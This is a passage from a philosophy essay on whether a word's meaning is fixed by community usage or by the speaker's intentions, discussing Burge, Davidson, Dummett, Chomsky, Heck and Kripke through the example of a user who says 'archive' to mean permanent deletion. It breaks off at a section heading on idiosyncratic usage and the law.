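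The Swedish philosopher Åsa Wikforss used the same thought against Burge. If the experts can be wrong about arthritis, the patient might be right, and the two societies in the story might just have different theories of the same disease. Sawyer replies that Wikforss has confused the patient's position with the storyteller's. A real patient can't rule out that the doctors are wrong, but Burge has stipulated that "arthritis" applies only to ailments of the joints in the first society. Such cases surely occur in real life too, since people sometimes simply get a word wrong.

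### Which experts?

If the shared meaning of a word depends on other people, it matters which people. Cappelen and Deutsch show that even for a technical word, where experts seem the obvious choice, it is surprisingly hard to say who the experts are. The world's leading authority on arthritis may speak only Mandarin and have no influence on an English word. A linguist who knows the history and grammar of "arthritis" may be as confused about the disease as any patient. That leaves people who know about the disease and speak English, but one of them may have learned the word carelessly and apply it to muscles too. To exclude this person, we would have to define the experts as those who use the word *correctly*, but then their use can't be what determines which use is correct.

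Ordinary speakers can also defer to the wrong authority. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine people who reject Western medicine and think that religious gurus are the real experts on arthritis. These people still use "arthritis" to mean arthritis, so using the word with that meaning doesn't require deferring to genuine experts.

Which authority a speaker defers to often depends on the conversation. Jackman notes that Burge has his patient speak to a doctor, whom the patient treats as an expert. The patient's remark amounts to "I know there is a disease you people call arthritis, and I think I have it in my thigh". If he complains to his brother that the cold makes his arthritis worse, he may only mean that it makes his knuckles and thigh hurt. But if the brothers are discussing a news report on arthritis, the medical meaning is again the natural one.

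### No sharp edges

Lassiter objects more generally to talk of "the community". He thinks the philosophers who rely on it, most of whom grew up speaking a standardized language with dictionaries, underestimate how gradually languages shade into each other. From Assam to Afghanistan, the speech of each village differs slightly from that of the next, and neighbors understand each other, although people at the two ends couldn't. Nobody could draw a line on the map where a word's meaning changes. Biologists can work with a rough notion of a species, but Lassiter thinks a theory of meaning needs a more exact notion of a community.

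Changes in meaning raise the same problem. The English word "bead" comes from a word for a prayer. People counted prayers on a string of small balls, and children who heard adults speak of counting beads took the word to refer to the balls. The first child to do so was mistaken, but that is now what the word means. Suppose that Burge's patient passes his mistake about arthritis on to his wife, his children, and then the whole neighborhood. If the community's usage determines what a word means, someone must be able to say how many people have to make the mistake before it stops being one. Lassiter thinks any definite number would be absurd.

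Lassiter's own proposal starts from the individual speaker. What a word means when a person uses it depends on whom that person would defer to about it if they had the relevant information. Lassiter writes "would" because the patient may never see a doctor, but the patient's belief about his thigh is still false if he would have deferred to one. The people a speaker would defer to make up that speaker's community for the occasion. This community needn't have a name or a border, and the same person can belong to several.

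Lassiter takes this idea from sociolinguistics. People adjust how they talk depending on who they are with, which linguists call *accommodation*. They *converge* on another person's way of speaking to show solidarity and *diverge* from it to emphasize a difference. Which they do depends on how they see themselves in relation to the listener, and they may misjudge how the listener will take it. Someone who speaks formally to seem polite may come across as pompous. Lassiter thinks speakers choose meanings in much the same way. If the patient accepts the doctor's definition in the surgery but goes on calling the ailment in his thigh "arthritis" at home, he is speaking two dialects and using the word correctly in each.

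### Tea at 6:30

Lassiter's example is the word "tea". A New Zealander tells him, an American visitor, that "tea will be at 6:30". He expects a hot drink, but the New Zealander means dinner.

Among New Zealanders who talk this way, nothing is wrong with the remark, because they would defer to one another about "tea" and they use it to mean dinner. But the speaker is addressing a visitor from outside that group. On Lassiter's analysis, she wants him to believe that dinner will be at 6:30 and is mistaken about which words will produce that belief. If she realized that he was likely to misunderstand, she would say "dinner". Lassiter therefore counts this as a case in which the speaker is referring to something different from what the word refers to in the conversation.

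It is odd to say that a New Zealander, in New Zealand, has used "tea" incorrectly because an American was listening. Lassiter seems to conflate being willing to switch words for a listener's benefit with being willing to admit a mistake. The New Zealander would say "sorry, I meant dinner" without concluding that she had misused "tea". The arthritis patient would say "so it isn't arthritis after all" and change his mind about what is wrong with his thigh. Only the patient's response is deference in the sense that matters to Burge. The New Zealander is being courteous, as people are even to listeners whose authority over their words they don't recognize at all.

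With this amendment, Lassiter's account gives a sensible answer about "tea". The New Zealander would defer to her neighbors about what the word means, not to the visitor, so it means dinner when she says it, whoever is listening. She may have been careless about what he would understand, but she used the word correctly.

The account also applies to very small groups. The helpers of the user who says "archive" for "delete for good" knew what she meant and may have started using the word that way themselves. If they did, the word had a settled use among them, as "arthritis" might in the patient's family, and a helper who put the files in storage would have misunderstood it. At a meeting with the company's records department, the same user might say "archive" and readily defer to the department on what it covers.

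## Meaning fixed by what a speaker intends to be understood as saying

Even on Lassiter's account, the New Zealander's word "tea" gets its meaning from other people, because she would defer to her neighbors about it. Davidson, in *The Essential Davidson*, starts instead with one speaker and one hearer, and asks what the hearer has to know to understand the speaker. He concludes that a common language contributes very little to that understanding.

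The essay is "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986). Its title is a line from Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, in which Mrs Malaprop means "a nice arrangement of epithets". A *malapropism* is a word used in place of a similar-sounding one. Davidson also gives examples from Goodman Ace, who wrote radio comedies, including "We're all cremated equal". Listeners understand these remarks easily because they notice that the ordinary reading is absurd and can work out the right word from the sound.

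The philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubted that he had ever been present when someone shouted "Water!" to warn of a fire and expected the hearers to take it that way. Davidson thinks such things happen all the time, often without anyone noticing. He himself believed that "malaprop" could not be a common noun, and found out he was wrong only after he had read the word in a magazine and understood it perfectly well.

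### First meaning

Smith (2017), in *Speaker meaning, utterance meaning and radical interpretation in Davidson's 'A nice derangement of epitaphs'*, points out that Davidson's argument requires Mrs Malaprop's *utterance* to have the unusual meaning. Davidson must therefore reject the obvious description, that she means one thing and her words mean another. Otherwise a defender of convention can say that the words kept their dictionary meaning and the hearer merely guessed what she was trying to say.

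An example in Lepore and Ludwig's *The Reality of Language* helps to explain why Davidson rejects it. Someone who has just heard Mrs Malaprop remarks, "And that's a nice derangement of words." The hearers must first take "derangement" to mean "arrangement", and then see that the speaker is being ironic. So the irony depends on a more basic meaning, which isn't the dictionary meaning.

Davidson calls this basic layer *first meaning* and defines it by the order of a speaker's intentions. When Diogenes tells Alexander to stand out of his sun, for example, he intends Alexander to take the words as a request to move. He intends this in order to get Alexander to move, and he wants Alexander to move in order to leave a good anecdote to posterity. The first meaning is the first thing in this sequence that Diogenes intends Alexander to grasp by recognizing Diogenes' intention. The anecdote comes later,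 and Alexander needn't know about it.

A good dictionary ordinarily gives a word's first meaning. But when the user with the unwanted files says "archive" to a helper who knows her habits, she intends the helper to take the word as "delete for good", and she intends this in order to free space on her disk. So the first meaning of her word is "delete for good". One could reserve the term "literal meaning" for what is in the dictionary, but Lepore and Ludwig think this would be a quibble, because one would still need a name for the kind of meaning that irony and metaphor depend on.

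### Three principles

Davidson lists three principles about first meaning that many philosophers and linguists would accept:

1. It is *systematic*. People understand sentences they have never heard before by working out what they mean from the words and the way the words are combined.
2. It is *shared*. If a speaker and a hearer regularly communicate, they must interpret the speaker's words in the same way.
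3. It is *prepared*. They learned this way of interpreting the words beforehand, and it consists of conventions or regularities.

Malapropisms are compatible with the claim that first meaning is systematic. Someone who realizes that Mrs Malaprop means "epithet" by "epitaph" can also work out what she would mean by "a rude epitaph" or "he has no epitaphs". Malapropisms are also compatible with the claim that first meaning is shared, since she and her hearer end up giving the word the same meaning. The difficulty is that the hearer didn't learn this meaning before she spoke.

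Most philosophers already accepted that hearers have to add something to the conventional meanings of words, as with "The cops are around the corner". Abreu stresses in *Temperate Semantic Conventionalism* that Davidson goes further by denying that understanding words is ever just decoding them, even before the hearer looks for a further message.

### Prior and passing theories

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of "theory" to describe what happens. By "theory" he means a description of how someone would interpret a speaker's words. He doesn't suppose that hearers have one in mind.

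The hearer's *prior theory* describes how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker before the speaker says anything. The hearer's *passing theory* describes how the hearer interprets the words. The speaker's prior theory is what the speaker believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and the speaker's passing theory is the one the speaker intends the hearer to use.

In the play, Mrs Malaprop is talking to Captain Absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what "epitaph" means according to each of their theories:

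| | Mrs Malaprop | Captain Absolute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior theory | epithet | epitaph |
| Passing theory | epithet | epithet |

Mrs Malaprop expects the captain to take "epitaph" to mean epithet, because she thinks everyone means that by it. On his prior theory, it means an inscription on a tomb. When he hears the whole sentence he changes his mind, and their passing theories now match, which Davidson says is all that complete understanding requires. She didn't share his prior theory, and he didn't know the passing theory they share until he heard her sentence.

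Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, says the crucial point is that the captain adjusts his theory of what Mrs Malaprop means in response to the very utterance he is trying to interpret. No amount of preparation would have removed the need for this, but next time he may expect "epitaph" to mean epithet when she says it, though not when anyone else does. In Davidson's view, hearers have different prior theories for different speakers. People ordering coffee or directing a taxi driver know almost nothing about the hearer, so they assume he will interpret them in the standard way.

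Proper names show how common these adjustments are. People get nicknames, visitors arrive and babies are born, and some hearers will have to learn each new name in the middle of a conversation.

The speaker and hearer may share a basic grammar and a stock of common words in advance, but the captain can't work out from these alone what "epitaph" means in this sentence. Davidson doesn't think there is also a shared method, in the strict sense, for dealing with surprises. People arrive at passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", much as scientists arrive at new theories, and nobody could write down rules for doing it.

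Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if languages are what many philosophers and linguists have supposed. Pietroski explains this as the claim that nothing has three features at once: a finite theory can describe it, people communicate successfully because they share it, and it consists of conventions they learned beforehand. This claim is compatible with saying that millions of people speak French.

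### Humpty Dumpty's mistake

If first meaning depends on what the speaker intends, people may seem able to mean anything they like by their words. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" and explains that by "glory" he meant "a nice knockdown argument". He says a word means just what he chooses it to mean. In 1968, the philosopher Alfred MacKay accused Keith Donnellan, who had written about how speakers refer to things, of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory.

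Donnellan replied that nobody can intend to achieve something by a means they believe can't work. I can't intend to get to the moon by flapping my arms, however much I want to get there. Similarly, a speaker can't intend to mean something by a word without expecting that the audience could take it that way. He added that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him because they knew the background.

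Davidson accepts this. Donnellan's words would mean that there's a nice knockdown argument for you, because he has given his readers enough to work it out. Humpty Dumpty's words don't mean this, because he knows Alice can't work it out. When she says she doesn't know what he means by "glory", he answers that of course she doesn't, until he tells her. Mrs Malaprop has no idea that her usage is odd, so she expects her hearers to understand her, and they do.

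Davidson separates the "glory" case from Donnellan's original topic. Suppose Jones says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a man who is in fact innocent. Jones may succeed in referring to that man, but the words "Smith's murderer" still refer to whoever killed Smith. In the "glory" case, the words themselves have a new meaning.

It is less clear how good the speaker's grounds must be. Davidson says a speaker can change a word's meaning if she *believes* the hearer has adequate clues, and adds that "perhaps" she must be justified in believing it. Lepore and Ludwig take his later view to be that a reasonable interpreter must be able to understand her. These conditions can give different results when the user says "archive" to an assistant that doesn't know her history. If she thinks everybody uses the word as she does, she satisfies the weakest condition, and she may also be justified, since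 every helper so far has understood her. But a reasonable interpreter without clues would take her to mean storage. If she knows the assistant is new and other people use the word differently, she is closer to Humpty Dumpty.

The evidence has to be available to the person the speaker is addressing, but other people may not be able to understand what is meant. Lazurca, in *Overhearing uninterpreted sounds*, imagines Jack telling Jill that it is "auspicious" that a friend didn't invite her to a party. Jill replies that she found it "ambitious". Both mean "suspicious", and they understand each other. Lazurca argues that Jane, an eavesdropper, could at best find out that the two words match, but not what they mean. She can't ask questions, and neither speaker has chosen words with her in mind.

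Jane could probably guess in this case, because the rest of the conversation is in ordinary English. Lazurca argues that Davidson's model has to work even if the speakers share no words with her or each other. Davidson could reply that Jane can also watch what Jack and Jill do, and that he never claimed every eavesdropper would succeed. But the example does show an advantage of common usage, which lets people understand words that nobody addressed to them.

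### When other people's usage matters

Davidson says that the connection between what a speaker means and what others mean by the same words is "neither essential nor direct", though he doesn't deny that most people use most words as their neighbors do. The connection matters only when the speaker intends the hearer to interpret her as he would interpret those others. A patient who wants to talk about whatever doctors call "arthritis" has such an intention. Without such an intention, the usage of people a speaker isn't talking to doesn't affect what she means.

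He also denies that people have a duty to speak as others do, and thinks they do it because it is useful. According to Lepore and Ludwig, he allows that someone who has agreed to cooperate with others may owe it to them, though not to the language, to use words as they do if the work depends on it.

Davidson still thought that language was social. In *The Social Aspect of Language* (1994), he accuses Dummett of misplacing the social element by treating the common language as more basic than the idiolect. For Davidson, this element is the relation between a speaker and someone who understands her. He also used this relation to answer Wittgenstein's question about what it is to go on in the same way. Two people notice each other's reactions to the things around them and come to expect those reactions. One of them goes on in the same way if she doesn't upset the other's expectations.

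Lepore and Ludwig object that two people can misperceive something in the same way, react as each expects, and so fail to notice that they have reacted differently from usual. People can also meet Davidson's condition without following a rule at all, as when each of two friends knows that a certain thing always amuses the other. Lepore and Ludwig suspect that nobody can explain in other terms what it is to follow the same rule. In that case, Davidson's account of first meaning doesn't answer Kripke's skeptic, who can raise the same doubt about what the speaker intends.

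### Dummett's replies

Dummett accepted that malapropisms happen, but couldn't see how studying them could show that there are no languages. He also thought this conclusion would undermine Davidson's work, since Davidson had spent years explaining how to construct a theory of meaning for a language.

In 1994 he conceded that sharing a language is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication, and said that Davidson was "right for the right reasons". He denied ever having thought otherwise. But he didn't think it followed that the common language was unimportant, or that idiolects were more basic. He argued that even if two people used entirely different words, each could presumably use the other's, so they would still share a language.

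Lepore and Ludwig find that much of the dispute disappears once its claims are separated. Knowing the conventional meanings of words plainly isn't always enough to understand a speaker, and they doubt that any reasonably sophisticated philosopher had denied this. Whether such knowledge is necessary depends on who is communicating. Two gods who each knew exactly how the other was disposed to use words could talk without any established conventions. Human beings can't, because they know how someone is likely to use a word only from that person's past behavior or from the habits of that person's community. Davidson had called conventions a "crutch" that people can't in practice do without.

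Dummett and Davidson also disagreed partly because the word "convention" has two senses. The American philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how people behave, and two people can understand a word in a new way without any such regularity. But a convention can also be an agreement, such as one between countries on how to treat prisoners of war, which they can make before there are any prisoners. In this second sense, Mrs Malaprop and the captain have a convention as soon as their passing theories match, and Davidson could agree with Dummett that communication always involves shared conventions.

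A disagreement may remain about whether a philosophical account of human communication can leave out something humans always need. Lepore and Ludwig compare such an account to an account of human knowledge that ignores the senses because an omniscient being wouldn't need them. They conclude that, for people, the public language comes first. A hearer begins with the interpretation common usage suggests and needs a reason to depart from it.

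This conclusion is sensible, but it concerns the evidence hearers have. A helper who has known the user for years has a reason to depart from common usage, and Lepore and Ludwig's argument gives no reason to think he would then be wrong about what her words mean.

### Chomsky and Heck on idiolects

The linguist Noam Chomsky starts with the individual for a different reason. He wants a scientific account of the part of the mind that lets people acquire and use language. Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, explains that this science studies an *I-language*, the system of principles in one person's mind that generates sentences and pairs their sounds with meanings. Chomsky contrasts it with *E-languages*, such as English or Swahili, which people imagine to exist outside any speaker's mind.

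Chomsky thinks that E-languages are too poorly defined for science. They lack the sharp boundaries that Lassiter looked for, and they can depend on politics. Serbo-Croatian stopped being one language almost overnight, while its speakers went on talking much as before. Chomsky compares asking whether two people speak the same language to asking whether Boston is near New York, because the answer depends on why one is asking. In his view, people can communicate wherever their I-languages overlap, and saying that they both know English explains nothing further.

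Chomsky applies this to Burge's arthritis patient, whom he calls Bert. A neighbor who hears Bert complain will first assume that he uses "arthritis" as she does, and will change that assumption if she has to. Appealing to a public language in which the word has its real meaning would add nothing to this description.

Dummett could accept all this as psychology and say that he was interested in communication. Richard Heck's *Idiolects* replies with an example of communication. Heck tells a student called Janet that "Prof. Parsons is teaching", and she leaves without knocking on Parsons's door. She comes to believe that he is teaching because of what she and Heck take the sentence to mean, not because of what it means in English. If she had thought it meant that the driver Benny Parsons was racing, she would have believed that instead.

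Agreement isn't enough. If both of them made the same strange mistake about the sentence, Janet would get the intended message only by luck. Dummett could say that this is why they both need to know what the sentence means in English. Heck replies that people can share a mistake without relying on luck. Heck once held the common belief that "livid" means red, and could have told a friend who also believed this that Jones was livid. The friend would have understood, and not by luck, since the belief is common. So people need to agree knowingly about what the speaker's words mean, but they can do this while both are wrong about the dictionary meaning.

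Heck then has to explain why Bert seems to be making a mistake. If Bert insists on *saying* "arthritis" for the ailment in his thigh, he is being stubborn but not incoherent. But his usage can mislead him when he listens. When the doctor tells him that he doesn't have arthritis in his thigh, Bert is relieved, although he has a serious rheumatoid ailment there. Anyone who wants to learn the truth from other people has a reason to find out what they mean by their words. This reason doesn't depend on a common language, and it applies to the doctor too when Bert describes his symptoms.

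People also come to use words in similar ways without aiming at a common standard. As a small child, Heck pointed to some purple fuzz on one arm and asked what it was. Heck's mother said, "That's a muscle," and for some time Heck thought that muscles were bits of fuzz. Even after Heck found out what other people meant by the word, it still sounded as if it meant fuzz until Heck had heard it often enough. Heck thinks that such changes, repeated across many speakers, can explain why people can usually talk to strangers.

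### The soup latrine

Ernie Lepore later defended convention more strongly, in a 2017 paper with Matthew Stone. They consider a speaker who admires a fancy bowl and calls it a "soup latrine". Hearers can tell from the situation that she is talking about something that holds liquid, but not whether she means a bowl, an urn or a tureen. Lepore and Stone think that hearers settle on "tureen" because they assume she was trying to say that word, with its conventional meaning. If so, she has only mispronounced the word, and convention still determines what she means.

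This explains slips well, but it shows only that the hearer uses conventional meanings as evidence, which Davidson never denied. She might also have been trying to say a word that she uses in her own way, such as "tartine", which means a slice of bread to everyone else but has always meant a tureen to her. To understand her, the hearer would then need to know her vocabulary rather than the public one.

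Lepore and Stone make a similar argument about new words. Dave Carnie coined "bromance" in the 1990s, and others have since argued about which friendships it covers. Lepore and Stone take this to show that Carnie's word had no definite meaning until a community settled on one. It seems more natural to say that Carnie meant something with vague boundaries. If he had meant nothing in particular, others would have had nothing to extend or argue about.

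Another way to defend convention is to revise Lewis's theory, which holds that members of a community try to say only what is true in their language and trust one another to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Mrs Malaprop and the captain still follow these conventions of truthfulness and trust. He looks for another reading because he assumes she is trying to say something true. A follower of Lewis could therefore apply the conventions to the passing theory on which the two converge. But this concedes Davidson's main point, because the language they now speak truthfully includes her meaning of "epitaph".

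The user who says "archive" isn't making the kind of slip Lepore and Stone describe. "Archive" sounds nothing like "delete", and if asked whether she had meant to say "delete", she would answer that "archive" was the word she wanted. A hearer could recover her meaning only by knowing how she has used the word before or by asking her what should happen to the files.

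## Whether a communal account of meaning tells a listener how to interpret

A philosopher who thinks that meaning is communal could object that the hearer has no need to ask. The word "archive" already has a meaning, which doesn't depend on this user's habits, and a helper who puts the files in storage has done what she asked. Written out in steps, the objection is:

1. A community's use of words determines what they mean.
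2. An instruction asks for whatever its words mean.
3. An assistant should do what an instruction asks.
4. So an assistant should read instructions by communal norms.

### Needing other people and agreeing with them

Kripke rejected the first premise, which many readers attribute to him, because the skeptic's challenge applies to a whole community as easily as to one person.

The weaker claim that nobody could mean anything without other people avoids this objection, but it is too weak to support the argument about instructions. Christopher Campbell's distinction in *Communitarianism, Interpersonalism, and Individualism in Kripke's "Skeptical Solution"* helps to show why. The argument depends on how far speakers must agree in meanings, not on how much they must have interacted. If the user can mean deletion by "archive" while everyone around her means storage, the community hasn't determined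 what she means by it, even if she needed other people in order to learn to talk.

| | Whom must a speaker have dealt with? | Must a speaker mean what others mean? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Some other person | No |
| Kripke, as many readers take him | A community | Yes |
| Kripke, as Campbell reads him | Perhaps only some other person | Not necessarily |

Campbell argues that Kripke's solution is compatible with both of Davidson's answers, although the two philosophers differ in other ways. He also suggests that even if a language-user needed a whole community, it isn't obvious that she would have to mean what its other members mean. For example, suppose the user needs people who can correct her. If she says some files are archived when they are only hidden, her old helpers can tell her she is wrong because they know what she means by "archived". They have to agree with her about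 which files are gone, but they don't have to use the same word for them.

Verheggen's own view of meaning also doesn't require a listener to share the speaker's usage. Tana (2024), in *Claudine Verheggen (ed.), Kripke’s Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, explains that Verheggen thinks an isolated person can't establish objective standards for words, and that such standards arise when people negotiate what counts as correct. Tana doubts that agreement alone can establish these standards and would put more weight on the negotiation. Two people can negotiate what one of them means by "archive" without the other adopting her use of it.

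### How much agreement Kripke requires

Campbell's conclusion is open to challenge. Kripke requires Jones's answers to agree with Smith's, but he says very little about a speaker who means something different from everyone else, so his account may be compatible with such speakers only because it doesn't discuss them. Miller, who also thinks the solution is compatible with Davidson's view, had to supply the conditions for saying that Jones means quaddition. Someone who thinks these conditions depart from Kripke's intentions could reject them.

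In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen compared the social side of Davidson's view with that of Kripke's. She and Olivia Sultanescu raised a more specific objection in 2019, which Miller reports. On Davidson's view, two people can come to understand each other only if they notice similar things and generalize in similar ways. They must be able to tell green things from other things before they have words for them. But they needn't then apply the same words to green things, or even classify them in the same way. Sultanescu and Verheggen argue that Kripke requires more, because he needs people to agree on how to apply expressions in particular cases.

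Miller replies with the example of John, who means green by "black". Unlike other people, John doesn't call the bottom half of the anarchist flag "black". By Miller's own test for unusual speakers, other people can still say that he means green by the word. They and John must find the same things similar in color, but they don't have to call the same things "black". Miller concludes that Kripke's condition is no stronger than Davidson's.

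The reply works for John because only his word is unusual. It is less clear what Kripke could say about someone who grouped things in a way that other people couldn't follow at all, though Davidson would have trouble with that person too. The user with the files is like John. Everybody has the idea of deleting a file for good, and she uses an odd word for it. So unless Kripke requires people to mean the same thing by the same words, a requirement he never states, his account allows others to say that she means deletion.

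Anyone who wants to keep the first premise therefore needs another argument for it. Malcolm's account might provide one, and so might Burge's, for speakers who defer to others. Suppose one of them succeeds, and "archive" means storage even when this user says it.

### What she said and what she meant

The second premise, that a person giving an instruction is asking for whatever its words mean, would still be doubtful. Kripke himself accepted the British philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what words mean on an occasion and what the speaker means by them. *Kripke on Donnellan* illustrates this distinction with the remark about the cops.

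In some of Heck's examples, the words conflict with the message. Janet has wanted a goat for a long time. If she means to tell Heck that she has bought a goat but says "coat" by mistake, Heck thinks she has said that she bought a coat, because the sentence a speaker utters settles what she said. But a listener may still know what she meant. If Janet asked a friend to feed her coat, the friend would feed the goat.

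Another of Heck's examples is close to an instruction. A hospital apparently put up a sign that read "No eye-injury is too trivial to ignore". Strictly, this means that people may ignore any eye injury, however trivial. The hospital presumably meant that they shouldn't ignore any, and most readers will take the sign that way without noticing its literal meaning. The ordinary meanings of the words, combined in the ordinary way, give the opposite of the advice the hospital intended, so the mismatch doesn't come from anyone's unusual vocabulary.

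"What an instruction asks for" could refer to what its words mean or to what the person giving it wants done. If it refers to what the words mean, the second premise is true, but it isn't plausible that an assistant should always do what an instruction asks, since a patient shouldn't ignore an eye injury because of a badly worded sign. If it refers to what the person wants, it is more plausible that an assistant should do it, but the second premise is false of both the sign and the order to archive the files. The argument looks convincing only if "asks" changes its meaning halfway through.

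A defender of common languages may reply that speakers care about what they say, not only about getting a message across. The British philosopher David Wiggins, whom Heck quotes, writes that a speaker aims "to say this thing and to be understood as saying it". He suspects that without a common language, saying something would be no different from merely being understood as wanting to communicate it.

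To test this, Heck imagines that Bob and Patrick have declared an "opposite day". Bob says "Gary is not home", and Patrick understands that Gary is home. Bob has communicated this, but he doesn't seem to have said it in the ordinary way. Heck thinks a common language isn't needed to explain the difference. Because of what Patrick tacitly knows about his own language, the sentence still *sounds* to him as if Gary is out, and he has to remember the agreement to work out what Bob wants to tell him. The user with the files doesn't have to reverse anything, because "archive" just sounds to her like deletion.

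Even if Wiggins is right and the user has failed to say that she wants the files deleted, this may matter mainly for deciding who is to blame. Heck, who used to think "livid" meant red, imagines telling Janet that Jones was livid. Janet, who knew the dictionary meaning, would have believed Jones was pale and might later have accused Heck of lying. Heck wouldn't have lied, but feels the misunderstanding would have been Heck's fault, not Janet's. Similarly, the user may have only herself to blame if a new helper stores her files. But a helper who knows she wants them deleted can't cite her poor choice of word as a reason to store them.

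An account of what gives words their meanings does not by itself settle how a listener should interpret them. It would if combined with what Abreu calls the "rigid conception" of communication, on which understanding people is only a matter of decoding their words. But a philosopher can reject that conception, as Davidson did, and still hold that common usage gives words their meanings. For instance, common usage gives "bank" at least two meanings, and a listener still has to work out which one the speaker has in mind.

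### Reading the person's mind instead

Even if a communal account of meaning doesn't tell the helper to follow communal norms, he won't escape Kripke's problem by ignoring the community and trying to work out what the user is thinking. The problem applies to intentions as well as to words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to see Sartre's play *No Exit* at the Hopewell Theatre on Wednesday. Going to the theater that day would fulfill the intention, but staying home to grade logic exams would not. So, as with rules, some things accord with an intention and others don't, and the skeptic can ask what makes this so. The user intends her files to be permanently deleted. But everything she has thought and done up to now also fits the stranger intention that files be permanently deleted if she gives the order before tomorrow and put into storage otherwise.

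Boghossian points out that the skeptic's arguments depend only on words having content, so they "apply to anything said to possess content", including states of mind. He considers two views of how language and thought are related. Wilfrid Sellars explained thought in terms of language, so if there are no facts about what words mean, there are none about what people think. Grice explained language in terms of thought, so nobody can raise the skeptic's doubt about words without also raising it about thoughts. The Encyclopedia adds Davidson's view that neither language nor thought is more basic, and on that view too the doubt about words extends to thoughts.

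Relying only on the user's habits would not solve the helper's problem, because he could mistake her errors for what she wants. The Encyclopedia describes someone who always forgets to carry, and so answers "28" when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions settle what she means by "+", then her answer is correct, although she has obviously made a mistake. Similarly, if the user always overlooks the backup folder when she deletes old files herself, the helper will conclude that she wants to keep the backups.

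Dispositional accounts also have trouble with very large numbers. Blackburn compared a person to a glass that would break if it hit a rock near Alpha Centauri. Boghossian answers that we can imagine the glass there without changing the glass itself, whereas someone might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. The Encyclopedia points out that a person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she now has the potential to become world champion.

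The helper can ask the user what she wants. People can generally say what they intend right away, without inferring it from evidence. Wright thinks this needs explaining, because an intention also has to fit what the person later says and does in situations she hasn't considered. The helper can use her answer without that explanation. Her answer won't satisfy the skeptic, because he will interpret it in some strange way too.

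The skeptic therefore gives the helper no reason to prefer the community's usage to the user's intentions, or the reverse. Blackburn argued similarly that a community is no better off than an individual. Kripke's solution doesn't favor the community's usage either. If people are entitled to say that Jones means addition, even though no fact of the kind the skeptic wanted makes it true, they can be entitled on similar grounds to say that the user intends to get rid of her files.

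### A rule to follow common usage

The helper might decide to take every word as the community takes it. Sider lists a related reply to the skeptic: someone means addition by "+" because she intends to mean what others in her community mean, and others have already added 68 to 57. The reply sounds promising because the community has done far more sums than she has.

But the community's record of sums is finite too, and "take words as others take them" is another rule the helper has to apply. Everything he has done to follow it so far also fits the rule "take words as others take them until tomorrow, and after that as people took them in 1900". If he adopts a second rule for applying the first, the skeptic can reinterpret that one as well.

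James Shaw, in the 2024 volume that Verheggen edited, thinks an ordinary notion of regularity can stop the paradox. He argues that people meant addition because addition is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of the good sums they have done. The skeptic may say that by "regular" they meant something else, which Shaw calls "schregular". Shaw answers that this could only cast doubt on what they meant by the word in the past, not on what it means now. Tana asks what makes a pupil's series less regular than the teacher's when the teacher corrects the pupil. Tana objects that choosing one continuation as the most regular already involves an interpretation, so the paradox returns.

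McDowell would say that people with the right training can often follow a rule without interpreting it. This is plausible, but it doesn't give a listener a reason to prefer common usage over the speaker's own. A helper who has worked for the user for years may hear "archive" as "delete" without interpreting it, just as a stranger hears it as "store".

The helper also needs to know *which* community to follow, a more ordinary difficulty that doesn't depend on quaddition. Heck imagines a friend, Steve, who also uses "livid" for red. Unlike Heck, Steve calls everything that lives in the water a "fish", including whales, as do many of the people Steve talks to. So Heck and Steve belong to the same linguistic community for "livid" but not for "fish". Both belong to many communities, and which one matters may depend on the word.

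Lassiter thinks a speaker's community depends on whom she identifies with. If so, the helper has to find this out about the user before he can follow communal usage. She might work with both librarians and programmers, who may well use "archive" differently.

### Why common usage is still the place to start

It is still reasonable to begin with the ordinary meaning of a word. A stranger can look up "archive" or remember how other people have used it, but usually can't look up what this user has meant by it. Even Chomsky, whose theory does without public languages, thinks that listeners start by assuming that other people speak as they do. That assumption is sensible if the listener is a typical speaker, but someone who wrongly thinks that "livid" means red would do better to begin with the dictionary.

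Common usage also helps speakers predict how others will take their words. If an ordinary speaker leaves the same note for ten helpers, she can expect all ten to do roughly the same thing. But this works only when speaker and listener both expect the ordinary reading. The user expects her old helpers to delete the files, and they know it. If one of them started following the dictionary without warning her, he would become less predictable.

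The best argument for reading people's words by common usage is that they have accepted responsibility for using words as others do. Dummett, whom Heck quotes, wrote that an English speaker "holds himself responsible to" ways of applying words that English speakers generally agree on, and also takes advantage of them. He thought that any description of how a person uses words must mention the person's "willingness to subordinate his use to that generally agreed as correct". This argument is better than the claim that a community determines what words mean, because it starts from the speaker's own attitude. If the user has this attitude, a helper who follows common usage can say that he is respecting it.

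Philosophers who start from idiolects also try to explain why people feel responsible in this way. Alexander George suggests that a speaker can be wrong about her own idiolect, because what a word means in it depends partly on how she would revise her beliefs about the word, after reflection, if she talked to other people. Heck objects that this makes the explanation circular. If she is wrong only because she would change her mind, her being wrong can't explain why she changes it. That would be like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to make people sleepy. Chomsky thinks that a speaker has a reason to conform only if conforming would serve some aim of hers, such as speaking like other people.

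Heck notes that the feeling that someone has made a mistake is stronger when fewer people share their usage. It is strong with Bert, because nearly everyone disagrees with him about "arthritis", and weaker with "livid", because so many people think it means red. The user with the files may be the only person who uses "archive" as she does, so she would probably feel that she had been using the word wrongly.

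However, she could admit this without changing her mind about the files. If someone showed her the dictionary, she would probably say that she should have said "delete", not that the files should go into storage after all. Her accepting correction about the word doesn't mean the dictionary settles what should happen to her files. It would be different at a meeting where she lets the records department decide what "archive" covers, because there she wants her listeners to follow the department's usage, even if she is wrong about what it is.

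These considerations support common usage as a default, but not as a requirement. If it were a requirement, a helper asked to "archive" files would have to store them even if he knew that the user wanted them deleted. A longtime helper has better evidence of what she wants than the dictionary definition, and she expects him to act on it. If a new helper knows only that she said "archive", his best guess is that she wants the files stored.

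## When a person's usage is idiosyncratic, and how the law decides such cases

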